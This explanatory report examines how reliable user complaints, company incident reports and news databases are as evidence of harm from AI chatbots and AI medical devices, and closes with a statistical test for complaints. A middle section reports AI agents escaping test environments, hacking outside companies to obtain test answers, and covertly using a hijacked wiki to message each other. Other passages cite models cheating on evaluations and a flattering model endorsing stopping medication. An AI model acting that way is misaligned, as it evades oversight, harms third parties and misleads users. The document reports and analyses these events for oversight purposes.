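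Suicidal planning isn't rare in the general population either. In a US government survey for 2022, about 1.5% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the previous year. That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, which covers a single week and only what people typed into ChatGPT. Multiplying OpenAI's figure by 52 wouldn't give a yearly one, because many of the same people will appear in several weeks. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in its detection method can shift the numbers considerably.

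Estimating the harm caused by ChatGPT would require comparing its users with similar people who did not use it, or comparing users who had been given different versions. OpenAI has the data for the second comparison, but in October it published a test of the chatbot's answers instead. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated tests found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the earlier version. This suggests that the product had improved, but it does not measure how many people the earlier version had hurt.

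### Two faults that users noticed first

OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and users soon complained that the model had become absurdly flattering. In one widely shared screenshot, it praised someone for having stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to reverse the update on April 28 and later published an explanation.

OpenAI's tests and a trial with a small number of users had given good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway. It also said that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have rewarded agreeable answers. These ratings probably helped cause the problem that users' complaints later exposed. Users had rated pleasant answers one at a time, and those who complained had noticed a pattern.

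The April update can't explain the Utah complaint, which the FTC received in March. It also doesn't fully explain what happened to Brooks, who has since sued OpenAI. His amended legal complaint (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) alleges that ChatGPT was a useful tool for nearly two years, then changed without warning and drew him into delusions in May. By then OpenAI had withdrawn the update, though the version it restored may have had a milder form of the same problem.

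The second case concerns Claude. In August and early September 2025, users complained that its answers had become worse. On September 17 Anthropic confirmed that three software faults had overlapped:

- It had sent some requests to servers set up for a different use. This affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, at first, and 16% in the worst hour.
- A configuration error sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
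- An error in how the software selected likely words made some answers worse.

Anthropic's routine tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about. The complaints were confusing because the three faults had different symptoms on different systems. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server. The others may have seen nothing unusual from that fault and could honestly say that Claude was fine.

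Some users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately supplying a weaker model to save money. The company denied ever reducing quality because of demand. If that is true, the users were right that quality had declined but wrong about why, much like the drivers who correctly reported that their Toyotas had sped up but mistook the cause. Only Anthropic's own account supports the denial, though it describes the faults in enough detail to be credible.

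In both cases, many people could see the fault in ordinary use, and the company had logs and an earlier version to compare it with. A complaint that ChatGPT worsened one man's delusions has neither advantage.

### Has any wave of complaints proved unfounded?

No regulator appears to have published an investigation that disproved a wave of complaints about a chatbot, as NHTSA largely did with sudden acceleration in Teslas. The nearest example is from 2023, when users complained that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. An OpenAI executive replied that heavy users were noticing flaws they had missed before.

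*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, then seemed to confirm the users' complaints. It reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version usually answered "prime" and the June version usually answered "not prime", so the drop could reflect a change in the model's default answer rather than a loss of ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had also marked the June version's code as failing when it came with extra formatting.

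When Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime to their test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between versions. Its behaviour had clearly changed, and it was worse at this task. The evidence neither showed nor ruled out the general loss of intelligence that many people had complained about.

Hardly anyone with access to the logs has investigated complaints about AI systems, so the fact that no wave of complaints has been clearly disproved is little evidence of how reliable they are.

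### Reports about AI medical devices

Medical devices that use AI have a longer record, because manufacturers must report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. Three studies found that these reports often don't show whether the AI was involved.

In 2024, Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. They judged that 108 (25%) might be related to the AI, while 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. Many of the rest concerned ordinary faults in machines that happened to include AI.

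In *More than algorithms* (2023), David Lyell and colleagues examined 266 events involving 25 devices. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor scanner image, contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% involved mistakes in how people used the device, but those events were about four times as likely to harm someone. An agency that concentrated on the most common kind of report would have paid the least attention to the events most likely to cause harm.

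Boris Babic and colleagues found 943 reports on 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five of the devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Probably more than a few of the others also had faults. A hospital may not recognise a missed tumour as a software error, and the reporting form wasn't designed to capture a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change.

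In February 2026 Reuters reported on a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker had added AI in 2021. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other problems afterwards. The increase is large enough to justify an investigation, but the later period was longer and more surgeons may have been using the system. The system's current owner said there was no credible evidence that AI had caused any injury.

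### What prompted the major inquiries into chatbots?

Individual complaints may have contributed to the major US inquiries, but no public evidence shows that they prompted any of these inquiries. FedScoop reported that the FTC's spokesperson did not say whether the agency was using the complaints in its database to investigate any AI service. Other sources of information are easier to link to the inquiries, at least by timing.

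| Step | Date | What had become public beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| FTC orders on companion chatbots | September 2025 | A press investigation, a filing by consumer groups, parents' lawsuits |
| Several states' subpoena to OpenAI | June 2026 | Lawsuits and press reports about suicide and violence |
| FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Opened summer 2026 | Growing concern about AI safety; the companies also disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other systems |
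| Eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI | October 2026 | Florida's lawsuit and dozens of private ones |

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor for harm, especially to children. Reuters had just reported that Meta's chatbots could have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. In June, PYMNTS reported, more than 20 consumer organisations had complained to the FTC and state attorneys general that Meta and Character.AI were enabling unlicensed "therapy bots". An investigator could test that allegation by opening one of the bots and asking about its qualifications, without relying on any user's memory.

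The FTC's order required a company official to swear to the answers and to explain any that were incomplete. In June 2026 the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that debates about companion chatbots centered on anecdotes and high-profile incidents, and that the resulting study could give lawmakers empirical evidence (Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*).

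That month several states subpoenaed OpenAI about the safety of its users. The Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) notes that the company had already faced criticism over ChatGPT's alleged encouragement of suicide and crime, and over its use of health data. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively".

On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for younger users. The states were following an approach that had worked before, since Meta had recently agreed to an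 $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

Unlike an FTC complaint, a lawsuit gives both sides ways to obtain evidence, but its allegations are equally unverified at the start. Some lawsuits never reach a verdict. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died sued Character Technologies in 2024, and a judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. The case settled in January 2026, and the parties did not announce any payment.

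Another lawsuit shows what a company may already know when it receives a complaint. A woman suing as Jane Doe says she reported a stalker whose delusions ChatGPT was reinforcing, and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing more. She also alleges that OpenAI had earlier suspended the man's account over possible mass-casualty weapons activity, and that staff reviewed the account and restored it the next day (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). If her allegations are true, OpenAI could have checked her complaint against its own records immediately.

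Complaints, lawsuits and press coverage also draw on one another. One person who asked the FTC to shut down xAI's chatbot Grok over antisemitic posts cited The Atlantic and Rolling Stone as evidence. In January 2026, six days after the order on the Character Technologies settlement, a lawyer asked the FTC for its internal records on AI harm to children, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. When a complaint cites a news story and a lawsuit cites the complaint, all three share a source.

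The FTC confirmed its latest investigation on September 30, 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the agency had opened the case that summer. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported that the FTC declined to give details, so the link with the hacking incidents is inferred from the timing and from what the agency asked for next.

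On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. People had complained to the FTC about marketing and privacy, so complaints may have influenced that part of the demands. Complaints are unlikely to have prompted the part about security incidents, because those involved AI agents escaping from the companies' own test environments, where no customer could have seen what went wrong.

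## How reliable are the official incident reports that complaints are compared with?

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves reported the escapes to regulators. Agencies usually trust a company's report more than a customer's complaint, because the company has the logs and can be punished for lying. But the company also decides what to look for, what counts as an incident and how to describe it, and often nobody checks the report.

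### Company reports under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives companies two separate reporting duties. One, in the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They must report incidents that lead to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
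- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The report goes to a national market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale. The company must file it as soon as it finds that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a violation that affects people in several countries.

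The company then investigates its own product. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause of the incident. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the authority can request documents, evaluate the system and impose fines, so an authority with enough staff can check the company's account.

Article 73 lets the company send an incomplete report first, but gives the authority only seven days from notification to take appropriate measures. The authority may therefore have to act before the company has finished investigating, much as it would with a complaint.

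Providers were due to start reporting in August 2026, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, according to Cooley. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to those built into other products, the trade association Leaseurope says. Even if Article 73, which requires the reports, kept its original start date, it can hardly bind anyone until the rest of the high-risk rules apply.

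The guidance is also late. The law required the European Commission to issue it by August 2, 2025, but the Commission didn't publish a draft until that September, and it took comments until November 7. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none appears to have come out. According to Hunton, the draft says an incident or malfunction can include a significant drop in accuracy. That would cover the gradual decline that the FDA's form for medical devices wasn't designed to capture, but only if the decline led to one of the serious harms.

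The other duty already applies. It covers providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. They must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act doesn't set a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed does. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the code's limits as five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Commission has also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

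A European case like the one in Utah might meet the definition if ChatGPT had seriously harmed the son's health. But OpenAI would have to know about it, and the mother complained to the FTC partly because she couldn't find a way to contact the company.

### Complaints under the AI Act

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they have not been harmed. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article does not require it to investigate or decide each one. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes an online Complaint Tool for systems that the AI Office supervises directly. ChatGPT is probably one of them, since the Office oversees systems whose provider also made the underlying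 model.

Article 89 gives a separate right to complain to *downstream providers*, companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model. Their complaint must describe the facts, name the rule and explain why they think the model's provider broke it. They can run the same prompt thousands of times and keep the results, which most individual users can't do. But they may be in a dispute with the provider over price, or afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on.

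Under Article 90, the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel needs only a reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Office can then demand information or evaluate the model. An alert can therefore prompt an inquiry without being a verified finding, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* notes that the panel can also request information itself.

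Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from its panel of scientific advisers from August 2025 until it gained full powers a year later. The panel's members took up their posts on June 1, 2026, so there was nobody to send an alert for the first ten of those twelve months. The Office is small, with about 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

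### American reporting rules

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports on general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models (those trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

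SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. The Office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Reviewing a report also does not mean verifying it. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and from 2027 the Office will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. Outsiders therefore will not be able to check whether a complaint matches a company's report.

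Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three state laws give the same very narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

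A developer may not know whether an incident meets those conditions until someone has investigated it. Arnold and Llerena object that the law therefore requires a report only once the developer knows what the report would help to find out. The report can also lack detail, since these laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. One user's delusional episode would almost certainly fall outside the definition, even if a relative documented it well.

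NHTSA's rule for cars is older. Since 2021 a standing order has required companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving or driver-assistance software was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the version in force since June 2025, companies must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Less serious crashes of driverless vehicles go into a monthly report. Companies no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a car needing a tow, so a fall in reports after June 2025 doesn't show that the software improved.

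NHTSA warns that a carmaker whose cars send back little data may learn from customers that its software was on during a crash, or may never find out. Some official incident reports are therefore complaints that a company has passed on. A carmaker whose cars send back more data will also report more crashes than an equally safe rival.

| Rule | Who reports | Time limit | What checking follows |
|---|---|---|---|
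| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread violations | The company investigates; the national authority can evaluate the system |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code sets limits in days | The AI Office can demand information and test the model |
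| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | The state must review the report but need not verify it |
| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator oversees developers |
| NHTSA standing order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | 5 days; monthly for lesser driverless crashes | NHTSA can request data but doesn't verify every report |

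### What companies left out

Carmakers in the United States have had to send NHTSA regular counts of death and injury claims since 2003, but these reports have sometimes been incomplete. Honda left out 1,729 claims over about 11 years, which it blamed on data-entry mistakes, wrong codes and an overly narrow reading of the law. In January 2015, NHTSA fined it $70 million for this and for other missing reports. In December 2015, Fiat Chrysler also agreed to pay $70 million over similar failures dating back to 2003.

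Missing claims distort comparisons between companies. When NHTSA ranked the Chevrolet Cobalt against other models in 2011, it used manufacturers' reports of deaths and injuries. In such a ranking, a manufacturer that leaves out claims looks safer than it is and makes more honest rivals look worse.

The inspector general's 2015 audit found that NHTSA did not verify these data and in effect relied on an "honor system". Wording was a problem as well as omission, since some makers wrote "strange odor" instead of reporting a fire. A search for "fire" would miss those reports. An owner whose car was burning would presumably use the word, so the complaints may have been more accurate on this point.

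A company can also file a report on time but omit the most serious part of the incident. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash under NHTSA's standing order but did not mention the dragging. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and it later accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. The company had video of the crash, so better data would not have prevented the omission.

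Late reports are harder to notice because they look like any others once they reach the database. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had reported numerous crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

Medical device makers have the same problem on a larger scale. They normally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, injury or malfunction. Everhart and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2025) examined about 4.4 million of these reports and found that 71% were on time, while about 9% came more than six months after the maker learned of the event. An analyst who looked only at reports from the last few months would therefore miss some problems that the maker already knew about.

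### Databases built from the news

Public databases depend less on companies' honesty and much more on journalists. Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link to a published story, and its editors remove duplicates by combining stories about the same event into one entry. The event may still be unconfirmed.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, relies more on automation. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find news articles about harm from AI, sort them by type and group those on the same event. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only some incidents. The European Commission nonetheless wants the AI Act's reporting to align with the monitor, which would at least let people compare the two.

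News coverage favours dramatic events. Suppose AI products cause 10 deaths and 50,000 wrong charges in a year, and reporters cover half of the deaths but only one in 10,000 of the charges. (These numbers are invented.) A database built from news reports would contain five entries of each kind. The six complaints about accidental annual Claude subscriptions would probably not appear.

Trends are unreliable for a similar reason. If newspapers assign twice as many reporters to AI, the number of entries can double even if the amount of harm stays the same, just as a warning about a drug can increase the number of reports about it.

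Like news stories and lawsuits, a database entry can share its source with a complaint. For example, an entry based on Gizmodo's article about the Utah complaint would not corroborate the mother's account. The databases are more useful for finding similar cases, especially when an entry links to court documents or a transcript.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

Incidents in 2026 show why regulators want company reports and how much those reports can miss. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agent ran on its own models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an environment without internet access. According to Arnold and Llerena, the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

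Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to Foo (2026), EU officials said the next day that Anthropic and OpenAI had both told them about the incidents before they became public. A customer's complaint could not have given officials the same information. Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had attacked it, but only OpenAI could explain what the agent had been trying to do.

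However, OpenAI's knowledge was incomplete. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports, based on the company's own technical account, that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. In September, outsiders revealed two earlier incidents.

In the first case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Next Web.

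The second involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a flaw. Their account was an unverified complaint, though a technical one. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the registry, but said they had done so for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm the attempted exploitation, so the most serious allegation remains disputed. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

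Even the existence of a report can be hard to establish. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quoted a spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as saying during a discussion of the wiki that the Commission had received an incident report. The Next Web took this to be a report on the wiki and noted that Regnier would not say when it arrived, but Euractiv wrote on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the filing.

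The law may allow companies to leave some incidents unreported. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and lawyers are unsure how this applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems. OpenAI has said that it never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If companies don't have to report such incidents, regulators would depend on victims and outside researchers to discover them, even though the companies know most about them.

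OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, as summarised in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so receiving one does not in itself mean that the Commission suspects a violation.

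Citing a Bloomberg story, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by December 6 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. More than four months after the disclosures, it had not announced any finding. A company's early report helps a regulator ask better questions, but the regulator still has to check the answers.

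The inquiries also give companies a reason not to look for or report incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, and it has concentrated on two companies that disclosed their incidents. A rival that monitored its agents less closely might have had similar incidents without detecting them. The Commission can reduce this problem by treating late or missing reports more severely than prompt ones.

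### Comparing the sources

Independent tests avoid some of these problems, because testers can choose what to examine and don't have to wait for harm. Months before the Hugging Face breach, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the models it tested "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. This was an early warning of the tendency behind the breach, but it did not show that a model would attack another company. Testers also need access to the model, which is hard to get when the developer hasn't released it.

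| Source | What it covers | How fast it arrives | Main bias | What an agency can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Anything that people notice and blame on a product | The same day, or years later | Publicity, unequal willingness to complain, mistakes about the cause | The person's records, and the company's logs if they still exist |
| Company reports | Serious incidents that the company finds and considers reportable | Usually within days of discovery, but discovery can take months | Narrow definitions, mild wording, weak monitoring | Logs, tests and staff accounts, if the agency demands them |
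| News-based databases | Events that journalists hear about and find newsworthy | Days to months | Dramatic events and famous companies | The articles and court documents, but seldom the event itself |
| Independent tests | Behaviour that testers look for in models they can use | Sometimes before release | The choice of tests; rare failures and long conversations are easy to miss | The whole test, if others can use the same version of the model |

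These sources overlap so little that a complaint with no matching company report may still be true. Suppose an official thinks an alleged harm has a 10% chance of being real, and that the company would never report a harm that hadn't happened. If the company would report 90% of real cases, the absence of a report lowers the probability to about 1%. If it would report only 5% of them, the probability falls only to 9.5%. The state laws don't require companies to report one user's delusional episode, so the lack of a report is practically no evidence that a complaint about such an episode is wrong.

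## Can complaints be tested statistically before anyone verifies them?

Even without a company report to check complaints against, an agency can learn something from who is complaining. If a group's share of complaints is much larger than its share of users, the product may be harming that group more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, by Jessica Dai and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, turns this idea into a statistical test.

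### Comparing complaints with users

The agency first divides users into groups, for example by age and sex, and finds each group's share of the product's users. It then chooses a factor, β, and raises an alarm when the evidence shows that a group's share of complaints exceeds β times its share of users. If β is 2, a group that makes up 10% of users would have to account for more than 20% of complaints to raise an alarm.

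Unlike the disproportionality ratios that drug agencies use, this test compares complaints with the people who use the product, so it needs exposure data. It also detects only unequal harm, so it would miss a chatbot that harmed every group equally, no matter how many people it harmed.

### Why repeated checks need a different test

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst checks the data once. If the analyst checks ten times as the data accumulate, and stops at the first significant result, the chance is about 19%. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is practically certain. But an agency can't sensibly wait for a preset number of complaints while people may be getting hurt. It needs a *sequential test*, which limits the total chance of a false alarm however often the analyst checks.

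The paper's preferred version works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next complaint will come from a particular group. The odds are fair if the group's share of complaints is exactly β times its share of users. If the share is lower, the gambler should expect to lose money, so large winnings are evidence that the share is higher. After each complaint, the gambler has

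$$W_t = W_{t-1}\times\left(1+\lambda_t\,(x_t-\beta\mu)\right)$$

Here $W_t$ is the money after complaint $t$, $\mu$ is the group's share of users, and $x_t$ is 1 if the complaint came from the group and 0 otherwise. The gambler chooses the stake, $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1 before seeing the complaint, based on how earlier bets went. For a group with 10% of users, a factor of 2 and a stake of 0.5, a complaint from the group multiplies the money by 1.4, and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.9.

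The alarm goes off when the money reaches the number of groups divided by α, the accepted chance of any false alarm. With 29 groups and an α of 0.1, the threshold is $290. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with $1 and has no advantage has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching $290. The chance of a false alarm in any of the 29 groups is therefore at most 29 in 290, or 10%.

Watching ten times as many groups would raise the threshold to $2,900. Because the winnings multiply, reaching it would take only about 40% more complaints at the same rate of growth.

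### From complaints to relative risk

An alarm shows that a group is overrepresented among complaints. The group's *relative risk* is the rate at which its members suffer the harm, divided by the rate for the average user. To estimate relative risk from complaints, the agency has to assume something about how readily people complain.

Let $\rho_G$ be the number of complaints per actual harm in the group, and $\rho$ the same figure for all users. Both include mistaken complaints. The number of complaints per person is the rate of harm multiplied by the number of complaints per harm, so

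$$\frac{\text{share of complaints}}{\text{share of users}}=\frac{\text{complaints per group member}}{\text{complaints per user}}=\frac{\rho_G}{\rho}\times\text{relative risk}$$

If the left side is at least β, and the group complains at most $b$ times as readily per harm as the average, then

$$\text{relative risk}\ \geq\ \frac{\beta}{b}$$

In the paper's example, no group complains more than 1.25 times as readily as the average, and one group's share of complaints is at least 1.75 times its share of users. That group's relative risk is therefore at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, which means its members suffer the harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

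The agency doesn't need to know whether 5% or 50% of harmed people complain, only how much more likely than average harmed people in one group might be to complain. But setting a limit on that difference protects only against false alarms. If a group suffers twice the average harm and its harmed members are half as likely to complain, its share of complaints will equal its share of users and the test will miss the harm.

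The paper also derives a minimum for the actual rate of harm in a group. This minimum depends on how often harmed and unharmed members complain. If the factor is 1.5, unharmed members complain as often as the average user, and harmed members complain twice as often, at least half of the group must have been harmed. These assumptions don't suit a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. If one user in a million complains on average, and 5% of harmed people do, harmed people complain 50,000 times as often as the average user. The minimum then falls to about one person in 100,000.

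### Myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccines

Covid-19 vaccines based on messenger RNA raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, especially in young men. To see how soon the test would have detected this risk, Dai and her colleagues ran it on the myocarditis reports in the US vaccine database, VAERS, in the order they arrived. They used 29 groups based on age and sex, and an α of 0.1.

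They started with a factor of 2 because they assumed that no group would send mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. Under that assumption, a group with no real cases could not have a true ratio above 2. They also tried two tests that count each group's reports directly, one with an exact guarantee against false alarms and one with an approximate guarantee. All three tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first.

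| Test | Reports needed, factor of 2 | Reports needed, factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate counting test | 34 (February 22, 2021) | 70 (March 30) |
| Betting-style test | 61 (March 23) | 80 (April 5) |
| Exact counting test | 69 (March 28) | 111 (April 20) |

On April 27, five weeks after the betting-style test would have raised an alarm, CDC director Rochelle Walensky said the agency had looked for a signal in more than 200 million doses and not seen one, according to Reuters' *U.S. CDC has not seen link between heart inflammation and COVID-19 vaccines* (2021). A month later, the CDC acknowledged in *Myocarditis and Pericarditis Following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination* (2021) that reports had increased since April, especially among adolescents and young adults. By June 11, VAERS had received 1,226 reports, with a median age of 26, according to the CDC.

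The test's lead over the CDC is probably smaller than these dates suggest. Dai and her colleagues chose myocarditis in advance, knowing it had turned out to be a real side effect. They suggest that case studies in early 2021 could have pointed an agency to it. An agency watching 1,000 conditions at once would have to reach $290,000 to raise an alarm. At the same rate of growth, that would take about 135 reports, which VAERS did not have until late April.

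Watching every condition this way would also produce many useless alarms. Older people have more strokes with or without a vaccine, so the test would soon flag strokes in people over 75. Myocarditis is also more common in young men than in other people, even without vaccination, so the alarm shows that young men had more myocarditis after vaccination than others did, but not that the vaccine caused it. Drug agencies address this problem with observed-versus-expected analysis, which compares the cases in each group with that group's usual rate.

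The replay may also have used a fuller database than the CDC had at the time. *CDC Says It Has Seen No 'Signals' Linking COVID Vaccines and Myocarditis* (2021), a Military.com article from late April, reported 45 myocarditis reports in VAERS since January. The replay already had 61 by March 23. Different search terms might explain the gap, or staff may not have finished processing some of the reports by late April.

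### Mortgage denials

The paper's second experiment examined what happens when many complaints don't involve the harm in question. It took records of about 183,000 people who applied to three of the largest US mortgage lenders in 2019 and simulated complaints from those who were turned down. The harm was denying a loan to someone with low debt relative to their income. The experiment covered 115 groups based on race, sex and age.

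The table shows results for the betting-style test with a factor of 1.2, averaged over 100 random orderings of the complaints.

| Who complains after a denial | Chance of complaining, from healthiest to weakest finances | Most that any group over-reports ($b$) | Complaints before the first alarm | True relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 90%, 50%, 30%, 10% | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 |
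| Everyone | 100% | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 |
| Mostly people with weak finances | 10%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 |

The test flagged groups with a clearly higher risk even in the last row, where the people with the best grounds for complaint were the least likely to complain. The formula did not guarantee this, since 1.2 divided by 2.7 is only 0.44. The approximate counting test did much worse in one of these trials, with a factor of 1.6 and complaints mostly from people with weak finances. It raised an alarm after 271 complaints on average, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05.

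A higher factor makes an alarm more meaningful but can greatly delay it. With a factor of 1.8 and complaints mostly from people with healthy finances, the betting-style test needed an average of 16,425 complaints to raise an alarm, and in one of the 100 runs it had raised none after 40,000. Even a correct alarm would not prove discrimination, because the public mortgage data leave out credit scores.

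### Would it work for a chatbot?

Suppose minors make up 8% of a chatbot's users but 20% of the complaints about it concern them, a ratio of 2.5 (invented figures). If a harm to a minor is at most twice as likely to lead to a complaint as the average harm, minors' risk of harm is at least 2.5/2 = 1.25 times the average user's.

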